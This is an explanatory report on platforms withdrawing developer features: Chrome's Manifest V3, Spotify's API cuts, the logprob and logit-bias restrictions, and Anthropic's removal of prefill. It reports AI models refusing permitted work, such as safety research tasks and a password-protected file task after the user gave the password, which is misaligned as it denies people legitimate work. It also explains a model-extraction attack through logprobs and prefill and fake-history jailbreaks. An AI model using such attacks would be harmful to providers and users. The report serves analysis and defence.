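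In October 2018, Google announced changes that became Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. Ordinary extensions would no longer be able to use the webRequest API to block or change requests. Google offered a replacement, declarativeNetRequest, in which an extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them, so an ad blocker doesn't need access to the requests.

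Google supported the change by reporting that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used webRequest. It didn't say what share of honest extensions used it, so the figure doesn't show whether webRequest was more common among malicious ones. The 42% also includes extensions that only watched requests and never blocked any.

Extensions can still observe people's browsing under Manifest V3. The digital rights group EFF (2021) quoted a Firefox manager who said that malicious add-ons mostly want to collect data, which they can do without blocking anything. EFF had raised this problem in 2019, after a researcher exposed several extensions that may have leaked the browsing histories and other data of more than four million people. Google told reporters that its planned changes would mitigate or prevent such behavior. EFF replied that extensions would still be able to see which pages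 people visited and what was on them, and that only the ban on code downloaded after installation directly addressed the problem. EFF makes a privacy extension of its own, so it was not neutral, but its technical point was correct.

Google had a better argument for the new interface. Cronin (2019), in *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users*, wrote that people should be able to block content without exposing their emails and photos to the extension. This protects them even if the extension is harmless when they install it. Criminals sometimes buy or hijack popular extensions and turn them into spyware, and they can steal less data through an ad blocker that cannot read requests.

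That is a good reason to offer the replacement, but developers asked why Google couldn't also keep the original API, webRequest. Giorgio Maone, who wrote the security extension NoScript, proposed offering both and warning users of the privacy risk at installation. Google answered that developers who can choose between capability and security nearly always choose capability. It also said that webRequest slowed the browser, though EFF cited a 2020 study in which privacy extensions made browsing faster.

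Raymond Hill, the developer of the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected in January 2019 that his blocker could not exist under the proposal. In a comment reproduced by Giacomo (2019), he noted that the limit of 30,000 rules was too low even for EasyList, a widely used public blocklist. He was more concerned that developers would be unable to design new kinds of filtering.

Google was restricting the API in the name of security, but security companies and others who used it to protect people also objected in *Manifest V3*, a discussion that Koldaev opened in 2019. Ermes Cyber Security pointed out that a list of phishing sites can contain millions of entries and needs immediate updates. F-Secure worried about software that blocks malicious pages, and Amnesty International about an extension it was developing to protect people at risk of targeted attacks.

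Many critics suspected that Google's real purpose was to protect its advertising revenue. EFF saw an inherent conflict of interest in one company controlling both the dominant browser and one of the largest advertising networks. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, call the change a political act because Google chose among several workable designs and had an interest in the outcome. Google denied that it wanted to weaken ad blockers and said it was giving developers a way to make them safer and faster.

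Google did make concessions, amid what Android Police (2019) called public outcry and legal threats. It let extensions add rules while running, eventually raised the shared limit to 330,000 rules across all of a user's extensions, and repeatedly delayed the change. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that it began disabling old extensions in the main version of Chrome in October 2024 and stopped users from turning them back on in July 2025. CyberInsider reported that Google removed the last of them, including uBlock Origin, from its store on August 31, 2026. Firefox kept the old interface, so Chrome users who want the full uBlock Origin can still get it by switching browsers.

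Ad blockers fared better than their developers had feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the old and new versions of four of them, including uBlock Origin and its replacement, uBlock Origin Lite. In November 2024, an automated Chrome browser visited 114 websites ten times with each version. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, gave similar results. But the new versions left more visible gaps where ads had been.

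These results make a large loss unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The blockers typically stopped only two or three ads per site, and the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.8 ads either way. The researchers used default settings, did not examine video ads, and excluded sites that try to defeat ad blockers. Developers most need the freedom to invent new filters for those excluded sites, so the study doesn't test Hill's main objection.

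Nobody has measured the security benefit well either. Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, converted 517 malicious extensions to Manifest V3 and found that 30% still worked, or 56% after further changes. But the conversion was as likely to break an honest extension as a malicious one, and criminals can rewrite their own software. The test also covered Manifest V3 as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of removing blocking. Of the 517 extensions, 356 collected data about users, which EFF said would remain possible.

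Security therefore explains the new interface and the ban on downloaded code, but it doesn't fully explain why Google withdrew the old way of blocking from everyone who preferred it. Google may have wanted to protect its advertising business, to make the browser faster and easier to maintain, or both. If it intended to cripple ad blockers, it had largely failed by late 2024.

### Spotify's recommendations and track data

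Spotify's Web API lets outside developers build apps around its music catalog. On November 27, 2024, the company closed several parts of the API, effective immediately, to new apps and to existing ones in "development mode" that had no pending request for wider access.

Spotify withdrew developers' access to recommendations, related artists, 30-second previews in lists of tracks, and its own playlists. It also withdrew its measurements of individual tracks, such as tempo, key and "danceability". Spotify's *Introducing some changes to our Web API* (2024) gave the aim as "creating a more secure platform" and did not describe any threat.

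When Spotify withdrew API features, one developer who had spent months on a tool for finding tracks and building playlists lost the data while still writing code, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Are Spotify’s changes to third-party developer access meant to combat AI scraping?* Another wrote on Spotify's forum that the three features an entire application depended on had disappeared without warning. An emergency can justify withdrawing features this quickly, as it did when browser makers disabled SharedArrayBuffer. But an emergency is less plausible in Spotify's case, because it left the same data open to apps with wider approval.

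Ordinary security concerns are a poor explanation for which features Spotify closed. A song's tempo reveals nothing private about a listener, and a list of related artists doesn't help anyone break into an account. Some developers thought Spotify wanted to stop AI companies from collecting training data, which would also have pleased the record labels. Universal Music Group had reportedly asked Spotify in 2023 to keep AI services from scraping its songs. Other developers thought Spotify was holding back competitors to its own AI playlist feature. Spotify replied only that it was committed to a safe and secure environment for everyone involved.

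Spotify was more open about its business interests in later announcements. In *Updating the Criteria for Web API Extended Access* (2025), it reserved wider access for established apps that "help drive our platform strategy forward". It also said that more than 95% of applications fell short of basic security, privacy and licensing standards. That would justify rejecting those applications, but not judging the rest by their value to Spotify.

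In February 2026, Spotify said automation and AI had created new risks. Its *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026) limited each developer to one app in development mode, with at most five users, and required a paid Premium account. It also reduced the data these apps could request. Headphonesty's *Spotify Just Killed Thousands of Third-Party Music Apps* (2026) lists artists' popularity scores and follower counts among the data removed, so apps that ranked artists or tracked their growth could no longer do so.

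After complaints, Spotify postponed the data cuts for existing apps. It then raised the limit from one app per developer to 25 and made all of a developer's apps share one usage quota (*Web API quota updates for Development Mode*, 2026). For preventing bulk data collection, the shared quota is better than the one-app limit because it restricts how much data a developer can take without restricting how many projects they can try.

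Spotify closed parts of its API, but this did not stop bulk copying of its catalog. In December 2025, a group called Anna's Archive released 86 million songs it had taken from the service. The Record's *Spotify disables accounts after open-source group scrapes 86 million songs from platform* reports Spotify's explanation that the group copied the songs through user accounts over months. The API restrictions probably did not lead the group to use this method, since the API had offered only short previews and the group wanted whole songs. But restricting developers still left this route open to people intent on copying the catalog.

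A commercial interest therefore explains Spotify's 2024 withdrawal better than security does. It is less clear which interest mattered most, because developers can use the same data to train an AI model or to build a competing playlist app. Preventing unauthorized training might also benefit musicians, but Spotify could have given that reason at the time and let developers respond.

### How can an outsider test a stated reason?

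Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, and a decision can have several, but they can compare what the company closed with what it would have closed if its stated reason were the only one. A poor match gives developers grounds to ask for a better explanation, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. The company may be keeping details of an attack secret to avoid helping other attackers, or it may have removed a whole feature because a partial restriction would be too expensive to maintain.

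Exemptions show whom a company trusts. Google kept blocking through webRequest for extensions that businesses and schools manage centrally, and said that their administrators understand their own systems. This exemption fits the security reason, since somebody other than the developer has checked the extension. Spotify's preference for apps that advance its strategy is unrelated to security.

The amount of abuse remaining when the company acted also matters. Cronin reported that Google's earlier measures, including a much larger review team, had reduced malicious installations by 89% since early 2018, but he argued that review alone couldn't catch everything. EFF thought Google should properly enforce its existing store policies before limiting what legitimate extensions could do. To settle the disagreement, Google would have had to publish how much abuse remained and how much of it required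 the ability to block requests.

The most useful evidence may come from a competitor that made the opposite choice. If letting extensions block requests is a serious danger, Firefox users should now suffer more from malicious extensions than Chrome users, after allowing for other differences between the browsers. The Firefox manager's remark in 2020 that the problem was at a manageable level is only weak evidence, because it came years before Chrome disabled the old interface. The same kind of comparison is possible when one AI provider keeps a feature that another has removed, as DeepSeek has done with prefill.

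## Was it enough to restrict log-probabilities and logit bias instead of removing them?

In December 2023, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind privately warned several AI companies that customers could use log-probabilities and logit bias to recover part of a model. Google and OpenAI kept both features but limited what a customer could learn by combining them. This made the attack about ten times as expensive without preventing it. The limits were probably enough, because the attack revealed little that could hurt anyone and both features had legitimate uses. OpenAI has since removed log-probabilities from some of its most capable models, and its documentation doesn't explain why.

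### What developers do with the two features

The publisher who sends uncertain headlines to an editor depends on logprobs, as do many others who sort things automatically. Microsoft offers logprobs with some speech transcription models so developers can judge how confident the model is in a transcript. A program could use them to flag a doubtful drug name for someone to check against the recording. Sneiderman (2026) adds in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* that people use them to detect invented facts.

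To set a sensible threshold, a developer needs to know whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 90% are correct about 90% of the time. Without logprobs, the developer can ask the model for its confidence, but the reply is generated text, not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Logprobs also help people who test models. A multiple-choice test normally shows only which answer the model chose. Logprobs show whether the model gave that answer a probability of 95% or 40%, so a tester can detect an improvement before it changes any answers.

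Developers mainly use logit bias to control output, for example to limit replies to "yes" or "no", but some combined it with logprobs. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer describes strongly favoring a few tokens so that the returned probabilities would cover only those. OpenAI's restriction on combining the two features affected this use most.

### Why a model's scores reveal its size

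Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has condensed its work on the text into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer of the model turns the list into scores with one multiplication:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers, $z$ holds the $v$ scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $W$ is a fixed grid of parameters with $v$ rows and $d$ columns. The vocabulary size $v$ is much larger than the hidden dimension $d$. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimension in Meta's LLaMA models ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

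Suppose a tiny model has a hidden dimension of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. The score for "yes" is the first hidden number, the score for "no" is the second, and the score for "maybe" is their sum. A prompt that produces the hidden numbers 3 and 1 gives scores of 3, 1 and 4, and a prompt that produces 2 and 5 gives scores of 2, 5 and 7. The third score never adds information, so someone who saw enough of these scores could work out that the model computes all three from only two numbers.

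In the same way, the 100,000 scores of a model with a hidden dimension $d$ of 4,096 can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways, which means they lie in a subspace with at most $d$ dimensions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that this low-dimensional structure remains after softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An API can therefore reveal the hidden dimension without returning raw scores.

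An observer needs the scores of thousands of tokens to see the pattern, and OpenAI's API returned only the top five. But the observer could use logit bias to work out the rest. The hidden dimension gives a clue to a model's total parameter count, which companies often keep secret, because wider models usually have more parameters.

### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues tried their attack on five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024.

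| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. For the GPT-3.5 models, they only estimated the cost of recovering the layer, to protect the parameters. OpenAI asked them not to publish those models' hidden dimensions.

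Withholding those numbers probably protected very little. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently and published an estimated width of 4,096 for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because designers usually use powers of two and because errors in the data could only have made the measurement too high. Most known models of that width have around seven billion parameters, though some have many more.

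If both guesses are right, the last layer holds about 6% of the model's parameters. An attacker would get that layer scrambled by an unknown transformation, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. So a competitor could estimate the model's size, but could not run the model or copy its capabilities.

Carlini and colleagues had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They say they built a working attack in November and notified the vulnerable providers in December. The team waited to publish until Google had changed its API, after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI had followed on March 3, 2024.

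### What each defense would have cost customers

The paper proposed eight defenses. Most of them take something away from honest customers.

| Defense | What customers lose | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Control over output through adjusted scores | Prevents it |
| Replace logit bias with a block-list | The ability to favor a token or discourage it slightly | Prevents it |
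| Redesign the last layer | Speed, and probably a higher price | Prevents it |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Almost nothing | Makes the model look wider than it is |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in one request | Confidence scores limited to chosen answers | Makes it about ten times as expensive |
| Add noise to the scores | Accurate probabilities | Prevents it if there is enough noise |
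| Cap biased requests for each prompt | Heavy use of logit bias, and some privacy | Prevents it if the cap is low enough |
| Detect suspicious requests | Some privacy, and access for anyone wrongly flagged | Stops attackers who don't adapt |

With a block-list, a developer could still keep certain words out of replies. Forcing a choice between "yes" and "no" would require a list that could hold nearly the whole vocabulary, and OpenAI's API allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens at a time. A block-list would also break methods that imitate fine-tuning.

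A provider could prevent the attack without changing the API by redesigning the model's last layer, but it would have to train a new model, so this could not have protected the models already on sale. The attack works because the last layer uses one multiplication to turn a short list of numbers into a long one. A provider could split this step into two, with a nonlinear operation in between, but the second part would need more parameters than the square of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is over ten billion parameters, more than Finlayson and colleagues guess GPT-3.5 has in total. They point to other designs that avoid the weakness and perform well.

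False dimensions would inconvenience customers least. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, a model with a hidden dimension of 768, appear to have 1,024. If a provider based the cap on biased requests on the model's real dimension, the cap would reveal that dimension.

Anthropic needed none of these defenses because it had never offered logit bias. Its customers went without the feature's benefits, but they had no programs that removing it would break. A provider can avoid a difficult removal by checking what a new setting exposes before developers start to depend on it.

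### What the restriction changed

Google and OpenAI limited the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues call the simplest strategy. OpenAI's restriction was milder than a ban. According to the developers in *Logit_bias does not work now*, logit bias still steered the model's reply, but the returned log-probabilities no longer reflected the bias.

OpenAI had taken a similar step in 2023, when it stopped developers from combining logprobs with "echo", the option that repeated the prompt. Together, they gave the probability of every token in a text the developer supplied. A translator, for instance, could check which of two finished translations the model assigned a higher probability. Blocking the combination took this scoring method away from developers, but it also prevented attackers from using it to make the later extraction attack cheaper.

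Some developers learned of the March 2024 change when their programs stopped behaving as expected. One asked on the forum whether an outdated version of OpenAI's software was the cause. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another noticed at about the same time that the API could return the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

The longer list made up for part of the loss. A program that scores answers A to E can usually find those letters among the 20 most likely tokens. But if the model is more likely to start its reply with "The" or "Option", some of the letters may not be on the list, and the program gets no probability for them.

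A tenfold increase would raise the estimated cost for the GPT-3.5 models to between $20,000 and $80,000. That would deter a student but not a rival company with a budget for training its own models. The size of the increase also depends on the method. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a similar model at about $400 to $2,700 with logprobs and about $16,000 with an older method that doesn't need them.

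They add that an attacker has to pay most of this cost only once. Someone who has completed the expensive first stage can publish the result, and others can then reconstruct the model's full output with far fewer requests.

The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of a GPT-3.5 model would take up to 400 million requests even with both features available. Ten times as many would be up to four billion, and a provider should notice that many from one customer. An attacker could spread them over thousands of accounts, but that takes effort and creates more chances of getting caught.

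Restricting log-probabilities and logit bias was reasonable. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but it would have protected only the model's last layer, which has little known use to a competitor, and every developer who relied on the setting would have lost it. The case for removal would be stronger if someone found a way to use the last layer to recover the rest of the model. Google and OpenAI could still have removed the feature then, so they lost little by trying the restriction first.

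### The case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson and colleagues thought even a restriction unnecessary. They argue that customers can use the leak to check what a provider is selling them.

A hospital might test a model thoroughly before using it to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the provider then changes the model without telling anyone, those tests no longer apply. The subspace that contains a model's scores works as a signature, so the hospital could compare it over time. If the scores have changed but the subspace hasn't, the provider has probably altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If both have changed, it has probably fine-tuned the model more fully.

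The signature can distinguish between slightly different versions of the same model. Finlayson and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's signature but not those of the copies saved just before and after it. The same test could expose a company that secretly sells access to an open model whose license forbids commercial use. But slight retraining would change the signature, so a mismatch doesn't clear the company.

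They concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and that API practice did not need to change. Their argument about harm is convincing, since knowing the width of a provider's model doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Their argument about benefits is a good reason to keep logprobs but a weaker reason to let customers combine them with logit bias.

Most customers mainly need to know whether the model has changed, and a simpler test can detect that. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that requests a single token of output and compares the average logprob over time. Unlike earlier audits, it is cheap enough to run continuously. It doesn't need logit bias, so customers could use it under the March 2024 restriction, but not if the provider removed logprobs.

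### What still leaks

Logprobs can reveal secret details of a model even without logit bias. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026) that the logprobs from a single request are enough to work out a model's numerical precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each score and how it divides them up. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can make it slightly less accurate.

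They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit format for their scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. Around the time of its restriction, OpenAI began to return 20 logprobs, which made up for some of the developers' loss but also provided as many as this method uses.

The leak is minor. A competitor learns a small fact about how the provider runs its models, and a customer could use the same method to catch a provider switching to a cheaper format. The method depends on exact values, so adding a little noise to the returned numbers should defeat it. That would take much less noise than concealing the model's hidden dimension, and a publisher sorting headlines would not notice it.

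Logprobs can also expose secrets belonging to the provider's own customers. Companies that build chatbots usually give the model hidden instructions, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* presents a way to recover them from the probabilities returned with its replies. These companies can protect themselves by not passing the probabilities on to their users, so this risk is a reason to add a clear warning to the documentation rather than to remove logprobs.

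Logit bias is not entirely safe either. Working with open-source systems, Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that it can leak information about a model's scores even when the API withholds logprobs. They also showed that changing how the server processes the bias can suppress this leak without removing the feature.

These results show that restricting one combination of features at a time is a weak defense, because researchers keep finding leaks that need only one of the features. But providers can address some of these leaks without removing a feature, by adding noise or making changes on the server, with little effect on developers.

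### Which models still offer them?

OpenAI has nevertheless moved toward removing logprobs. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI stated in its *Changelog* (2026) that the model did not support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna now return logprobs only with reasoning (the work a model does on a problem before it answers) switched off. Developers can't switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get logprobs from those models.

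The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings that developers must remove, which suggests that OpenAI did not withdraw it at the same time. OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol mentions neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

OpenAI gives no reason for withdrawing logprobs, but a technical reason fits better than a wish to protect the last layer. Logprobs are still available on Luna with reasoning off, and the model presumably uses the same last layer in both modes. A reasoning model resolves most of its uncertainty before it writes the answer, so a 99% probability for the final word may be a poor measure of how uncertain the problem was. OpenAI also withdrew two settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, under the same conditions. Concern about distillation from the model's reasoning could also explain these withdrawals.

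Developers who used logprobs for classification may be able to use OpenAI's Decisions API instead, which launched in October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API is for "questions with bounded answers". A developer can ask for the probability that a condition is true, a choice from a fixed list, or a score against a rubric. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, sent it a photo of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0.

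Box, a company that stores business documents, uses the new API to decide where each document should go and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. In Box's test on 30 insurance certificates, the API was about five times as fast as OpenAI's general interface and equally accurate, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Thirty documents are too few to establish equal accuracy, but the test shows that developers can still route by confidence without raw logprobs.

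The Decisions API covers only some uses of logprobs, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a replacement for them. It answers questions about a text but doesn't give the probability of each word, so it can't help someone who wants to score a translation. Because it runs on Luna, a developer also can't use it to find out how confident Astra is, or to check whether OpenAI has changed Astra since last week.

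## Why did Anthropic remove prefill, and what did developers lose?

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting prefill on its new Claude models. The only reason it appears to have given is that these models follow instructions well enough that most uses don't need prefill. That is broadly true of the uses Anthropic had recommended, but developers can no longer make a new Claude model continue an unfinished reply from the exact point where it stopped. Some also learned from error messages that their programs had been relying on prefill unintentionally. Safety was probably part of the reason for the removal, because prefill was an effective way to get harmful output.

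### From recommended technique to error message

Anthropic had promoted prefill for years. Its old main guide to the feature called it a "powerful technique" for fixing a reply's format, skipping introductory sentences and keeping a model in character. In one example, Claude has been playing Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns when the user sends a photo of a muddy shoe. Without prefill, Claude drops the role and opens its answer as an AI assistant. When the developer starts the reply with the detective's name in square brackets, Claude answers in character and deduces that the shoe's owner is a doctor.

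Even before Anthropic removed prefill, it didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons about a problem before it answers. This is probably because a developer who writes the start of the reply settles part of the answer before the model has thought about it. Developers who wanted the best answers to hard problems had therefore already given up prefill.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17. If a request to either model ends with an unfinished assistant message, the API returns an error. Models already on sale kept prefill, but that has helped developers less over time. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Sonnet 5 also rejects prefill, and code that uses it can also fail on Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October as its new model for fast, high-volume work. Anthropic also scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which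 accepts prefill, for retirement on November 30. Developers who need prefill can still use Haiku 4.5, but that model is increasingly dated.

Anthropic introduced the main replacement, structured outputs, as a beta in November 2025. It took the feature out of beta on its own API on January 29, 2026, only a week before Opus 4.6 came out. The feature was still in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, two cloud services that also sell access to Claude. Many companies avoid beta features in products their customers depend on, so some developers lost prefill before they could comfortably adopt its replacement.

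### Was safety the reason?

Anthropic explained the removal by saying that most uses no longer need prefill. If so, developers lost little, but this doesn't explain what Anthropic gained, since a company can keep an unnecessary feature for the few people who still want it.

Prefill did pose a safety problem for Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that prefill attacks were "sometimes effective" at producing harmful behavior. In one internal test, the weakness was "quite serious" in an early version of the model, but targeted fixes reduced it to slightly worse than in previous models. The attack wasn't possible in Claude's chat app, because only the API let users write the model's side of the conversation. Nine months after the system card was published, API users could no longer start the newest model's replies.

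Prefill may have been especially useful to attackers because it only worked with extended thinking off. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, turning thinking off made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. If older models behaved similarly, attackers who used prefill were also using a model that was already more likely to comply.

The removal also has a good technical explanation. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason first and for how long. A developer who prefills a reply has to assume that no reasoning will come before it, which is awkward when the model decides whether to reason. On Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, thinking is always on, so the old restriction on using prefill with thinking would have ruled it out anyway. Anthropic has also removed settings with no obvious connection to harmful output.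 Since Opus 4.7, for example, developers have been unable to adjust the randomness of its top models' output.

But this can't fully explain the decision on Opus 4.6, where thinking was optional. Anthropic could have kept prefill for requests that left thinking off, as it had on earlier models. It also kept prefill working on Opus 4.6 for its own safety audits. But supporting a feature for one internal program is much easier than supporting it for every customer, so simplification may still have played a large part.

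Safety and a simpler API were probably both reasons to remove prefill, and the decline in legitimate uses removed the main objection. It would still help developers to know which reason mattered more. If it was safety, Anthropic should consider restoring prefill once its models reliably resist attacks. Better resistance wouldn't be a reason to restore it if Anthropic mainly wanted a simpler API, and developers would instead have to show that enough of them need prefill to justify the work.

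### Why complete replies are still allowed

Anthropic closed only the last, unfinished turn. Developers can still use full-turn prefill.

Invented replies would be hard to ban outright, because chat programs also have to send back the model's real ones. The API can recognize an unfinished reply by its position at the end of the conversation, but an invented reply in the middle looks like a real one unless the provider has kept a copy of the original or marked it.

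This weaker technique still works some of the time. Anthropic tested how often Opus 4.6 behaved badly after an automated auditor inserted harmful replies as if the model had written them, and found it slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. The scores come from about 2,400 simulated investigations per model, which also covered many other kinds of bad behavior.

Newer models have not steadily become better at resisting prefill attacks. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, even though it did better on most measures of alignment, including general resistance to misuse. Results were also discouraging for a related attack that uses a long invented history. Anthropic reported that on one test, Opus 4 went along with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, about as often as Opus 3, which is more than a year older.

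Attackers also have methods that don't involve the assistant's turns. When Anthropic reviewed the Opus 4.6 audits, it found rare conversations in which the model gave significant help with explosives or illegal drugs because of how the request was worded. Some attackers who relied on prefill have presumably switched to such methods. Nobody has published figures on how many did, or on how common prefill attacks by real customers were before the removal.

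### What replaced each use

Anthropic's prompting guide, the company's most detailed statement on the removal, lists the common uses of prefill and suggests an alternative for each. The last column of the table shows what developers lose by switching.

| What prefill was for | Suggested replacement | What developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Getting JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, or instructions with retries | Little for JSON, more for other formats |
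| Sorting text into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of valid labels | Little |
| Skipping the introduction | Instructions, with leftovers deleted afterward | Certainty about the first words |
| Reminding the model of its role | A reminder in the user's message | Certainty about the first words |
| Finishing a reply that was cut off | A new message that quotes the end, or a retry | A seamless continuation |
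| Getting past a mistaken refusal | A clearer request | A way to override the refusal |

Structured outputs are better than prefill for JSON. Prefilling an opening brace sets only the first character of the reply, so the model can still leave out a required field or add a comment that breaks the program reading it. With structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value each can hold, and the API makes the whole reply follow it. Writing a schema takes more work than typing a brace, but it prevents more errors.

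The old guide recommended prefill for XML, a format that marks each piece of data with a named tag. The schemas describe JSON, so a developer who needs XML has to ask for it in the prompt. Anthropic says newer models can reliably produce complex formats on request, especially if the program tries again when a reply comes out wrong, but each retry costs money and makes the user wait.

Developers sorting text into categories used to start the model's reply with something like "Category:" so that the next word would be the label. Anthropic suggests replacing this with structured outputs or with a tool that accepts only valid labels. A tool is a function that the developer describes and the model calls by filling in the required values. Developers could force the model to call the tool, but Anthropic removed that option in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. Anyone who had replaced prefill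 with a forced tool call in February, rather than structured outputs, therefore had to rewrite the same code about seven months later if they wanted the newest models.

A developer can tell the model to answer directly, without an introduction or phrases such as "Here is". This usually works, but Anthropic also advises deleting the occasional introduction that still appears. Deleting it is easy if the program saves the whole reply before showing it, but harder if the program displays each word as it arrives.

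Similarly, in a long role-play conversation, the developer of the Sherlock Holmes app can add a note to the user's message reminding the model to stay in character. The model will usually follow the note, but the developer no longer controls how the reply begins.

Without prefill, it is harder to resume a reply that breaks off. Suppose a connection fails when a model is 3,000 words into a translation. With prefill, the program could send those words back as the start of the reply, and the model would continue from the middle of the sentence. Now the program has to quote the end of the text in a new message and ask the model to continue. Because the model starts a new reply, it may repeat a phrase, add a remark about resuming, or translate a recurring term differently. Somebody has to check that the two parts fit together, or write code to do it. Anthropic also suggests rerunning the request,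 which avoids this problem but means paying for the first 3,000 words twice.

The same problem affects writing tools that let people edit a model's half-finished paragraph and have the model continue from the edited version. The tool can request this in a new message, but the model may still change the edited words.

Developers have no equal substitute for prefill when Claude refuses by mistake, because anything that overrides mistaken refusals would override justified ones too. Anthropic responds that Claude now makes fewer of these mistakes, and there is good evidence for that. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals among the Claude models it compared. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of its safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

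Still, 26% is a lot for researchers whose work the model turns down. Progress has also varied between models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse than Opus 4.6 on its test of safety research tasks. In one simulated office task, Sonnet 4.6 refused to work with password-protected personnel files after the user had given it the password. Prefill might have overcome some of these refusals. Without it, users can only rephrase the request, which may not work.

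### Programs that broke by accident

Some developers had used prefill on purpose and knew what they were losing. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period and that replacing prefills scattered throughout a program takes time. The post offers a small piece of software that sits between a developer's program and Anthropic's API and turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with those words. Old programs can then run without a rewrite, but the model may not follow the instruction.

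Other developers had used prefill without meaning to. Many programs are now agents, in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, assemble the conversation automatically and sometimes end it with a message from the assistant. Older Claude models continued from that message, so developers had no reason to notice. The new models return an error because the API treats any final assistant message as a prefill.

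In *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, jcbjoe reported that agents built with Pipecat, a voice agent framework, failed when they tried to use a tool on Sonnet 4.6. The error was that the conversation "must end with a user message". The suggested workaround was to add a blank message at the end, which LiveKit, another voice framework, had already done.

Agno, a third framework, had the more confusing problem of silent failures and malformed requests, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A silent failure is worse than an error message because the developer may not find out until a customer complains. Agno released a fix on April 2, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out, that checks whether a model accepts prefill and adds a user message if it doesn't.

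People who had written no code also got the error. In *Discourse AI*, a thread on the support site for the forum software Discourse, someone asked why an AI bot that had worked well with Claude 4.5 was failing with Claude 4.6. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity got the same message and reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that over 70% of requests were failing. The user couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google had changed something. Opus 4.6 had rejected prefill since its release four months earlier, so a change in Google's software is the more likely cause.

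We can't tell from these scattered reports how many programs broke. But they show that a provider can't measure dependence on a feature by asking who uses it, because most of these people would have said they didn't use prefill. Anthropic could have found both accidental and deliberate uses by looking for requests to its older models that ended with an assistant message.

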